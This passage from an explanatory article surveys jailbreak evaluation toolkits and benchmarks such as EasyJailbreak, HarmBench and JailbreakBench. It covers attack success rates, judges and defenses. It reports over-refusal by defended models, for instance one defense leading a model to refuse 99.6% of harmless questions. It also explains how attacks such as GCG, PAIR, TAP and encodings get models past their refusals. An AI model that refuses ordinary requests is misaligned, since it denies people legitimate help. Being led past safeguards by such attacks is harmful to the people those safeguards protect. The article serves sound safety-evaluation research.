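# Chinese-built jailbreak toolkits and defense evaluation frameworks

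## What a jailbreak evaluation measures

A jailbreak attack is a way of wording or altering a request so that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers typically train models to refuse requests involving weapons, fraud, hate speech and sexual content involving children. A defense is anything added to a model or trained into it to stop jailbreak attacks from succeeding. The literature on both is large. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with its own experiments, collected 272 papers on attacks, defenses, benchmarks and datasets.

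For a long time nobody could say which attack or defense worked best, because each paper ran its own test. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work on automated attacks, and the comparisons in those papers hardly overlapped. Since 2024 several groups have released open software that runs many attacks under the same conditions, and most of the newer packages also include defenses. Much of this software comes from China: EasyJailbreak from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, AISafetyLab from Tsinghua and Beihang universities, PandaGuard from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and TeleAI-Safety from China Telecom.

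### One request from start to finish

A bakery, for example, might train its customer chatbot to talk about everything in the shop except the recipe for its ginger biscuits. The recipe is harmless and stands in for the content that real tests use. A jailbreak evaluation of this chatbot would run as follows.

1. The tester takes a request from the test set, the list of requests that the model ought to refuse. This one asks for the biscuit recipe.
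2. The attack turns the request into an altered version. Many attacks hand the rewriting to a second language model, the assistant model.
3. The defense acts. In this case it is a filter that inspects the altered request, lets it through, and attaches a reminder of the bakery's rule.
4. The target model, which is the chatbot under attack, writes an answer.
5. The judge compares the answer with the original request and records a successful jailbreak or a failure.

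Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the same chain as a system of attackers, defenders, target models and judges. Their software, PandaGuard, lets a researcher hold some of these parts fixed and vary the others. Some defenses act on the finished answer, unlike the bakery's filter.

Judging the answer is the hardest step. If the chatbot declines, the attack has failed, and if it lists flour, ginger and oven temperature, the attack has succeeded. A harder case is an answer that tells a long story about a grandmother baking but never gives a quantity. A rule-based judge, which looks only for fixed phrases such as an apology, finds no refusal and records a success. A classifier judge (a model trained specifically to label answers as harmful or safe) or a prompted judge (a general language model with written scoring instructions) is more likely to detect that the recipe is missing, but either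 can make the same mistake. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier judge, which gave one story-based attack success rates of 40% or slightly more against two defenses. When the researchers looked at the answers, they found that many were fiction or repetitions of the question, with nothing precise or harmful in them.

### The attack success rate

The standard score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which the judge records a successful jailbreak. For a test set of *n* requests,

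$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(h_i,\; M_D(A(h_i))\big)$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th request, *A* is the attack that alters it, *M<sub>D</sub>* is the target model together with its defense, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) specifies that an answer should score 1 only if it violates the safety policy and addresses the request. The grandmother's story should score 0 because it doesn't address the request.

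Suppose a tester gives a model ten requests in plain form, then repeats them under an attack, and then under the same attack with a defense in place. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Attack, no defense | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
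| Attack and defense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

The defense lowers the ASR from 60% to 20%, but this is a net change. It stopped five of the six successful attacks and let a new one succeed on request 9, which the undefended model had answered safely. Hong and colleagues track such changes request by request and call this one defense backfire. The model answered request 4 in its plain form but gave no harmful answer once the attack had altered it. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, this sometimes happened because the model could not understand the altered request, so a low ASR can reflect poor comprehension as well as caution.

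The first row matters because a model may answer some harmful requests without any attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, therefore report a "resilience gap", the rate of safe answers to plain requests minus the rate under attack. For the ten requests above, the gap is 90% minus 40%, or 50 points. Across the eight openly downloadable models they tested, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content.

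Small test sets give coarse scores. With ten requests, a single answer changes the ASR by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues used 50 requests, so a single answer changes it by 2 points, and differences of that size between two defenses mean very little.

### Why a defense has no single score

Every attack success rate (ASR) is specific to a combination of target model, attack, defense, test set and judge. Hong and colleagues write each experiment as the tuple ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩ and note, "Changing any element changes the security question."

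Self-Reminder, a simple defense that adds a safety reminder to the model's instructions, shows how much the result depends on the attacks chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested it against 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, using the same requests and judge throughout. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% for one attack that mutates existing jailbreak templates, 12% for one that appends a computed string of characters, and 84% for AutoDAN, which generates prompts with a genetic algorithm. For another attack, the ASR was 48% with the reminder and 46% without it, a difference of one answer out of 50. The average over all 13 attacks was 21.3%, compared with 61.2% for the undefended model. That figure fairly summarizes these attacks, but a different list would have produced a different average, and a test using only AutoDAN would have made Self-Reminder look almost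 useless.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the target model. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2024) tested one attack on ten models, using the same requests and judge for each. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 6% of requests to Llama2-7B, a model of the same size.

The score also depends on settings within each part, such as which assistant model does the rewriting, how many attempts the attack may make, and a filter's threshold. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length at which the tester cuts off the answer could change the ASR by up to 30% with the phrase-matching judges of earlier papers. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the five parts and their settings match, which is rarely true of scores from two different papers.

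The ASR also doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This matters because, as Maple and colleagues point out, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Testers measure over-refusal on a separate list of harmless questions that sound suspicious. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, it pairs a request for help setting up a fraudulent charity with a request to describe businesses that misused donations in the past. In the AISafetyLab experiments, the Vicuna model refused 5.2% of harmless questions with no defense and 17.6% with Self-Reminder. With Erase-and-Check, a defense that deletes parts of a request and inspects what remains, the average ASR was 23.1%, but the model refused 99.6% of harmless questions.

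### What the attacker can reach, and the families of methods

Attacks differ in how much access to the target model they need. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, which are available to any chatbot customer. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, including its parameters and its gradients. Gradients measure how a small change to the input would change the output. Some authors add a gray-box class for attacks that use inputs, outputs, and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

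Researchers can run white-box methods only on models they can download. Hong and colleagues could try 20 attacks and nine defenses on downloadable models, but only 16 attacks and five defenses on models they reached through a company's interface. The access labels also vary between toolkits. AutoDAN is classified as gray-box in AISafetyLab and as black-box in PandaGuard, while Hong and colleagues run it only as a white-box attack. Comparing "black-box results" across toolkits therefore requires checking which attacks are in each toolkit's black-box category.

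Attacks fall into four families based on how they work. Hand-written framings wrap the request in a role, story or scenario. Encodings and rare languages put the request into a form that the model can still read but that safety training seldom covered. Automated search generates many variants, often using an assistant model to write them, and keeps the most promising ones. Multi-turn conversations spread the attack over several messages that each look innocent alone.

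Zhou and colleagues' scheme included only the first three families, and the early tools have the same gap. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists EasyJailbreak, HarmBench and JailbreakBench as limited to single exchanges. In its tests on 20 recent models, the most successful attacks adapted over several turns or coordinated several assistant models, and a few had success rates above 90% even on advanced models. Fixed templates often had success rates below 20% against the strongest models. A defense that does well against older single-message attacks may therefore have faced only the easier attacks.

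Defenses also fall into four families, according to where they act. The first filters or rewrites the request before the model reads it. The second steers the model while it writes, for example by shifting the probabilities of the next word. The third checks the finished answer and withholds or corrects it. The fourth trains the model further so that it refuses more reliably.

The boundaries between kinds of defense are also imprecise. Chen and colleagues classify SmoothLLM, which perturbs the request, as an input defense, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as a change during generation. The number of defenses of each kind in a toolkit therefore depends partly on who classifies them.

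### Toolkits, benchmarks and where they come from

A toolkit is software that runs the combinations of attack, defense, model and judge that the user chooses. A benchmark is a fixed test with published scores. Many projects are both. PandaGuard is a toolkit with 12 defenses, and the same team used it to build PandaBench, a benchmark that covers nine defenses, 19 attacks and 49 models. If a user swaps the judge in PandaGuard, the experiment is still valid, but its results are no longer comparable with the PandaBench scores.

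A benchmark can also exist without a public toolkit. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts, attack code and exact list of attacks, partly to keep developers from tuning their models to the test and partly to avoid handing out working attacks. As a result, outsiders cannot freely rerun the benchmark, though the team keeps the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers.

"Chinese-built" here refers to the institutions listed on a tool's paper, regardless of the authors' nationality or the origin of the methods the tool contains and the models it tests. EasyJailbreak's first experiments, for example, included two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Most cases are clear. The closest call is Jailbreak Foundry (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI agents to turn papers on attacks into working modules. One of its four authors is also affiliated with the University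 of Melbourne, but all four list the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so it counts. By this definition, six of the ten tools below are Chinese-built: EasyJailbreak, AISafetyLab, PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety, OpenRT and Jailbreak Foundry. Dates are those of first publication.

- February 2024: HarmBench (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, Microsoft)
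- March 2024: EasyJailbreak (Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory)
- April 2024: JailbreakBench (University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL, Sony AI)
- February 2025: AISafetyLab (Tsinghua University, Beihang University)
- May 2025: PandaGuard and PandaBench (Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and others)
- October 2025: PromptSecurity, the platform of Hong and colleagues (University of Connecticut, University of Alabama at Birmingham)
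- December 2025: TeleAI-Safety (China Telecom's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, with six Chinese universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences)
- January 2026: OpenRT (Shanghai AI Laboratory)
- February 2026: Jailbreak Foundry (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University, University of Melbourne)
- October 2026: MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (MLCommons, University of Warwick, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others)

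## How HarmBench and JailbreakBench are built

HarmBench and JailbreakBench came out within two months of each other in early 2024, and several Chinese toolkits later reused their test sets. HarmBench is software for running a fixed collection of attacks on many models. JailbreakBench is more like an archive with a scoreboard, where researchers submit the prompts produced by attacks they ran themselves.

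Mazeika and colleagues divide a HarmBench run into three stages: altering the requests, answering them and judging the answers. An attack may produce several prompts for one request, and each prompt counts separately in the attack success rate (ASR). The target model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one), so a second run should give the same answer. JailbreakBench provides standard code for answering and judging but leaves writing the prompts to the submitter.

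### The harmful requests

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench from 510 harmful requests. They counted only 58 distinct requests in AdvBench, a test set that several earlier papers used. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which several of the researchers used as a guide to write requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Two hundred of the requests are plain sentences like those in older test sets, 100 come with a passage of background text, 110 come with an image, and 100 ask for copyrighted books or lyrics.

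The team removed or changed requests that had a plausible innocent purpose. For example, someone writing ransomware or security software might ask for an encryption function, and model developers are unlikely to train a model to refuse the request. A test that counted the answer as a jailbreak would make an ordinary model look unsafe.

HarmBench also includes many requests meant to ask for something a search engine couldn't supply. To check this, one of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 random requests from each of three test sets. The searches found answers to 50% of the AdvBench requests, 55% of those in another older set, and none of the HarmBench requests with background text. The check was rough because it relied on one searcher and covered only one part of HarmBench.

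JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. The categories are harassment, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, tailored expert advice and government decision-making. All count equally, so a model loses as many points for giving personalized legal advice as for writing malware. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the requests, took 18 from AdvBench, and took the other 27 from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it.

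An attack's score can depend on where the requests come from. PAIR, an attack in which an assistant model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the AdvBench requests but 58% of the new ones. Chao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the different mix of categories in each group.

### Attacks and target models

HarmBench includes 18 attacks from 12 papers. One of them, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), is a white-box attack that appends a string of characters to the request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model is likely to agree to the request. TAP, a black-box attack similar to PAIR, explores several lines of rewriting at once. Other attacks evolve hand-written prompts, use persuasion techniques or alter images. Some attacks originally used closed commercial models as assistants. Mazeika and colleagues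 replaced these with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to save money, and acknowledge that this can weaken the attacks.

HarmBench tested the attacks on 33 models, 24 open and nine closed, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. These models date from around 2023, so the scores are out of date. Each attack did poorly on at least one model, though none of the models resisted them all. Size made little difference within a model family. GCG succeeded on 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of requests to the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and on 65.5% and 67.0% of requests to the two Vicuna models, which suggests that training matters more than size. The Claude and Gemini scores are harder to interpret because the testers couldn't switch off the companies' filters.

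The mix of requests also has a large effect on a model's score. Against the smallest Llama 2 model, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of the plain requests, 58.0% of those with background text and 3.0% of those for copyrighted works. HarmBench judges the copyright requests more strictly, using a program to check whether the answer reproduces the protected text. A test set with fewer copyright requests would have given the same model a worse score.

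JailbreakBench has a written threat model that defines what an attacker may do. The attacker may submit text of any length but no images, and may not change the developer's standing instructions to the model or write the beginning of the model's answer. Submitters label each attack as white-box, black-box or transfer. In a transfer attack, the prompts came from an attack on a different model. Chao and colleagues deliberately did not specify the attack code because they expected researchers to need different attacks for different defenses.

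Submitters to JailbreakBench must provide their jailbreak prompts. The archive stores each prompt with the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the attack's settings, so anyone can rerun or rejudge a result. Many earlier papers had withheld their prompts, and some websites that collected them had gone offline. Publishing prompts creates a risk of misuse, but Chao and colleagues argued that the risk was small because most attack code was already public and search engines could supply most of the information requested. They also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication.

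Publication may also have changed the result. In the original test, GCG prompts computed on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. After the release, their success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. A stored prompt is therefore a stable test only for a model that its developer can't change, such as one the tester has downloaded.

### Answer length and the choice of judge

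Phrase-matching judges can score the same answer differently depending on where the tester cuts it off, probably because a longer answer has more text that could contain a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens to stabilize the scores. JailbreakBench defaults to 150 tokens, so an answer that turns harmful after that point may count as a failed attack there but a successful one in HarmBench.

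HarmBench uses a trained classifier to judge responses to all requests except those involving copyright. The classifier checks whether the model tried to do what the request asked, even if it failed. Malware with a bug in it still counts as a jailbreak, but a discussion of malware doesn't. This separates the model's willingness to comply from its skill.

1. People labeled 600 answers, and the majority label counted as correct.
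2. The researchers adjusted written instructions for GPT-4 until its verdicts agreed closely with those labels.
3. GPT-4 labeled 10,000 to 15,000 new answers, and the researchers collected those on which it disagreed with Llama 2 13B, the model they were turning into a judge.
4. They trained the public version of Llama 2 13B on all the disagreements collected so far, then returned to step 3. They did this 15 times.

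The finished judge agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of the answers. It also did well on three kinds of trick answer: refusals that turn into compliance (95.7% correct), random harmless paragraphs (98.0%) and harmful answers to some other request (93.4%). The phrase-matching judge from AdvBench scored between 28% and 45% on these. The 93.2% may be somewhat high because the researchers had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same 600 answers. The paper gives no figure for how often the human labelers agreed with one another, so it is hard to know how much of the 6.8% disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

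Chao and colleagues compared six existing judges instead of training one. They collected 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, most of them from Vicuna, and three experts labeled each answer, agreeing about 95% of the time. Chao and colleagues also added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The table shows their results alongside the earlier HarmBench comparison. A false positive is a safe answer that the judge labels a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

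| Judge | Agreement, HarmBench comparison | Agreement, JailbreakBench comparison | False positives, JailbreakBench | False negatives, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 69.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 88.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench judge | 93.2% | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
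| Llama 3 70B with instructions | – | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The HarmBench judge scored highest in its own team's comparison but came fourth of six in JailbreakBench's. Chao and colleagues traced its false positives mainly to the 100 harmless examples. The judge may have labeled helpful answers to harmless questions as successes because the model had done what was asked. That would matter less in a normal HarmBench run, where every request is harmful.

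Chao and colleagues chose a prompted Llama 3 70B as their judge because anyone can download it. It outperformed GPT-4 by only about one answer in 300. OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4, which is also why Mazeika and colleagues had not used it as their final judge.

Many attacks use a judge to check their progress. If the same judge scores the final result, an attack may score well just by exploiting the judge's mistakes. JailbreakBench therefore forbids submitters from using its judge in an attack or defense. HarmBench supplies a separate judge for development, and splits its requests into 100 for development and 410 for the final test. However, the development judge also made 26 of the final judge's 41 errors on the human-labeled answers, so an attack that exploits one judge's mistakes may often work on the other.

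Together, these choices affect the scores. On Llama 2 7B, GCG scored 34.5% on HarmBench's plain requests and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG scores mainly to harder requests and a more cautious judge. But PAIR scored higher on Vicuna-13B in JailbreakBench, at 69% compared with 59% in HarmBench, so readers can't correct for the difference between the benchmarks with a constant.

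### R2D2, a defense trained into the model

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test their own defense, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 trains a model to refuse while GCG keeps searching for prompts that get around its refusals. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. At eight new prompts for each of 500 training steps, the attack alone would take over 1,300 hours on one processor, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved a few of them at a time.

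At each training step they drew eight prompts from the pool and ran GCG on them for five rounds against the current version of the model. They then adjusted the model to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big) - \log f_\theta(r \mid x) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Here *x* is the attack prompt, *t* is an agreeing opening, *r* is a fixed refusal, and *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The loss is high when the model is likely to agree or unlikely to refuse. The last term comes from ordinary training on conversations, which keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps the researchers reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The process took 16 hours on eight processors.

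They applied R2D2 to an open model, Mistral 7B, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base but no training to avoid harmful answers. These are the 2024 attack success rates on the 200 plain requests:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
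| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but TAP still succeeded on three out of four requests. GCG appends strings that rarely look like ordinary language, whereas TAP's assistant model writes normal prose, which R2D2's training did not include. R2D2 would rank far above Llama 2 in a test that used only GCG, but below it in one that used only TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several different attacks.

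R2D2 reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version. HarmBench can't detect over-refusal because it has no harmless requests.

### Defenses added around a model

Mazeika and colleagues left filters and other external defenses out of their large comparison, although users can add them to the software. They reasoned that a fair test of such a defense needs an adaptive attack, one designed against that specific defense, which HarmBench's fixed list of attacks can't supply.

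JailbreakBench comes with five external defenses. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each and compares the answers. The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. Erase-and-Check deletes up to 20 tokens. The two simplest defenses replace about 5% of the words with synonyms, or remove words that aren't in an English dictionary. Chao and colleagues tested all five by replaying prompts that had worked on the undefended model. On Vicuna-13B, the attack success rates in 2024 were:

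| Defense | PAIR | GCG | Popular hand-written template | Template with random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 4% | 73% | 68% |
| Perplexity filter | 69% | 3% | 90% | 88% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 17% | 1% | 24% |
| Synonym substitution | 22% | 11% | 17% | 2% |
| Dictionary filter | 61% | 18% | 89% | 91% |

The perplexity filter caught GCG's odd strings and almost nothing else. Synonym substitution, a crude defense, surprisingly reduced the random-search attack's success rate from 89% to 2%, probably because the search had tuned those prompts to an exact wording that a few synonyms could spoil. An attacker who knew about the defense could search for prompts that survive the substitution. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that replayed prompts give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and their documentation lists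 an evaluation based solely on stored prompts as an unsuitable use of the benchmark. R2D2 had a harder test in this respect, because GCG computed new prompts against the defended model itself.

A defense's performance also depends on its settings. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check both use Llama Guard to recognize harmful content, but Llama Guard missed 60.9% of jailbreaks in the comparison of judges. A better classifier might improve both defenses.

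JailbreakBench checks over-refusal with its 100 harmless requests. Without a defense, Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. The defenses raised these rates only slightly. For Erase-and-Check, this result is hard to reconcile with the near-total refusal that Zhang and colleagues later measured on a smaller Vicuna model, though their different questions and settings may explain the gap. Chao and colleagues describe the JailbreakBench measurement as a quick sanity check and note that developers might disagree about whether a model should answer some of the borderline requests.

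### Leaderboard rules and what remains for the user

JailbreakBench has separate leaderboards for open and closed models. Each entry lists the attack, the defense, the ASR, the average number of queries to the target model and a link to the prompts. The ASR doesn't measure how many queries an attack needs, which can vary widely. Against Vicuna, PAIR needed an average of 34 queries and GCG 256,000. Chao and colleagues accept attacks with any settings but reserve the right to inspect the prompts by hand and flag entries in which the judge made many false positives. They also flag any model or defense that refuses more than 90 of the 100 harmless requests, which is a generous limit.

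| Part of the test | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | None | 100 |
| Attack code | 18 attacks supplied | Left to the submitter |
| Answer length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | Llama 3 70B with instructions |
| Defenses in the published tests | Trained into the model | Added around the model |
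| Adaptive attacks on external defenses | Left to the user | Left to the user |

The last row matters most when choosing a defense. Both teams consider adaptive attacks necessary, but neither provides a standard way to create them, so two researchers can follow the same benchmark and still put very different amounts of effort into attacking the same filter.

### Use and upkeep in 2026

Both benchmarks remain in use, but it is unclear whether either team still updates its code or reviews new submissions. In January 2026 the JailbreakBench website still carried the label "v0" and invited contributions. In its June 2024 documentation, the team had promised minor corrections to the test set but no major updates. HarmBench's judges were still downloadable in June 2026 from Hugging Face's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies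 for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardized benchmark.

Other groups have also reused parts of the benchmarks. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, gives models the 400 text requests of Mazeika and colleagues without any attack and uses a different judge. Its "HarmBench" score therefore does not measure resistance to the 18 attacks. A Stanford catalog of benchmarks marks this version as saturated, which means that it no longer separates the best models. The catalog also holds the answers that Chao and colleagues released and results from the original experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, with the verdicts of both the trained judge and phrase matching.

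The 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models, and some testers now also measure the attacker's effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading model, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The research organization FAR.AI estimates the attacker's costs in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the four leading models it tested. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

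## EasyJailbreak: Fudan's attack toolkit and its first benchmark

EasyJailbreak appeared in March 2024, a month after HarmBench, and addressed the same problem, that results from different jailbreak papers were hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that some papers also came without code, so anyone who wanted to compare those attacks had to rebuild them from the description, which took time and could introduce mistakes. The team built a single program that assembles attacks from interchangeable parts.

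### Four parts in a loop

The user first supplies the harmful requests, a target model and starting templates, called seeds. Some attacks also need an assistant model and a judge model, so one run can involve three language models. The program then repeats four steps.

1. The Selector chooses which candidate prompts to work on. This matters when an attack makes several variants of every prompt and soon has too many to try. Some selectors choose at random or in turn. Others favor candidates that have done well so far but occasionally try the rest.
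2. The Mutator alters the chosen prompts. It may apply a fixed rule such as an encoding, ask a language model to rephrase or translate the text, or follow the target model's gradients.
3. The Constraint discards variants that would probably waste a query, such as those that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful meaning.
4. The target model answers the remaining prompts, and the Evaluator scores the answers. It can be a rule-based, classifier or prompted judge, depending on the attack.

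The scores go back to the Selector, and the loop repeats until it meets a stopping rule. The user then receives a report with the attack success rate (ASR) and every prompt, answer and score.

Zhou and colleagues call a ready-made combination of parts a recipe. TAP, an attack that explores several lines of rewriting at once, uses all four parts, but most recipes don't. Only two of the 12 list a constraint, and ICA, an attack based on worked examples, uses just an evaluator. The main content of ICA is presumably in its starting template. The scheme is therefore better suited to attacks that search for a prompt than to attacks that a person wrote in advance.

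### What the design makes easy and what it leaves out

The main benefit is reuse. Three recipes share the part that rephrases text, and five share an evaluator. A researcher with a new way of altering prompts can write one mutator and reuse the rest, or keep a recipe fixed and change only the target model. Fang and colleagues found that in their own system, Jailbreak Foundry, an average of 82.5% of each attack's code was shared, and the attacks took 58% fewer lines than the versions their inventors released.

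Wang and colleagues rate EasyJailbreak low for ease of setup, because its settings are hard-coded, and medium for ease of adding parts. They were presenting a competing toolkit, OpenRT, though it also comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped build EasyJailbreak.

A rebuilt attack may also be weaker or stronger than the original. Zhou and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers but did not compare their versions' success rates with the published ones. Fang and colleagues made that comparison for 30 attacks in their system. The average difference was 0.26 percentage points, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it. An effective attack may therefore score low in a toolkit because it was reimplemented poorly.

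The released framework has no defense module, and its loop has no step at which a defense could act, although Zhou and colleagues write in their conclusion that it simplifies work on defenses as well as attacks. A user can still test a defense trained into a model by loading that model as the target, but would have to write the connecting code to test an external filter. EasyJailbreak also has no measure of over-refusal. One of its constraints measures perplexity, as JailbreakBench's perplexity filter does, but it helps the attacker by removing odd-looking prompts before the target model receives them.

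### AdvBench, the test set

The team took its benchmark requests from AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created to test their GCG attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. AdvBench contained 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly. It also contained 500 instructions on the same themes, including threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. An attack succeeds on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, though Zou and colleagues said that deciding this might take human judgment. The lists later grew to 574 strings and 520 instructions, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025).

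Zou and colleagues built AdvBench from content that most safety-trained models already refused to produce when asked directly. They did not intend it to settle what a model should refuse, and they expected that the list might have to change as developers' rules did.

Two tests on "AdvBench" may not use the same requests. Zou and colleagues themselves used 100 instructions in one experiment and 388 in another. Zhou and colleagues don't state how many they used.

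Many of the instructions are also near-duplicates, as the HarmBench team's count showed. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) likewise complained that many prompts differed only superficially. A model that answers one version of a request will probably answer the others, so the 520 instructions give much less information than 520 independent ones would.

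Another criticism concerns the wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found an unusual number of overt cues, such as openly naming the crime, which real offenders rarely do. A defense that merely recognizes such words could do well on either test set but perform poorly in real use.

AdvBench has nevertheless remained popular. Fang and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare 30 attacks on ten models, and reproduced only attacks whose inventors had reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench.

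### The March 2024 benchmark

Zhou and colleagues ran 11 attacks on ten models and had GPT-4-turbo judge the results. They say the toolkit contains 11 attacks in some places and 12 in others, probably because TAP is one of the 12 recipes but is missing from the results. They give the overall attack success rate as 60% in the abstract and 63% in the results. The individual scores average 63%.

The table below gives their average for each model. The last three columns group the same scores by attack type: three hand-written framings, three encodings or rare languages, and five automated searches.

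| Target model | All 11 attacks | Hand-written | Encodings and languages | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57% | 55% | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 31% | 70% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 5% | 48% | 37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37% | 1% | 52% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83% | 66% | 83% | 93% |
| ChatGLM3 | 77% | 61% | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 65% | 80% | 75% |
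| InternLM 7B | 71% | 53% | 90% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 72% | 97% | 93% |

These models are long out of date, but the table still shows how the mix of attacks affects a ranking. GPT-4 has a lower average than Llama 2 13B, mainly because five of the 11 attacks are automated searches, which seldom worked on GPT-4. If the three attack families counted equally, GPT-4 would have the higher average, 38% to Llama 2 13B's 34%.

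Zhou and colleagues attribute the rare-language attack's low success rates on Llama 2 (2% and 0%) to the model's poor command of other languages. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Vicuna models in the test are built on Llama 2 and the same attack succeeded on 94% and 100% of requests to them. Llama 2's safety training probably played a part.

CodeChameleon, which hides the request with personalized encryption, had the highest average, at 80%. Six of its nine authors also worked on EasyJailbreak. The result may be sound, but a team is likely to implement its own attack more faithfully than someone else's.

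Automated search was by far the most expensive family, requiring 764 hours on Llama 2 7B and 804 hours on Llama 2 13B.

### One evaluator during the attack and another afterwards

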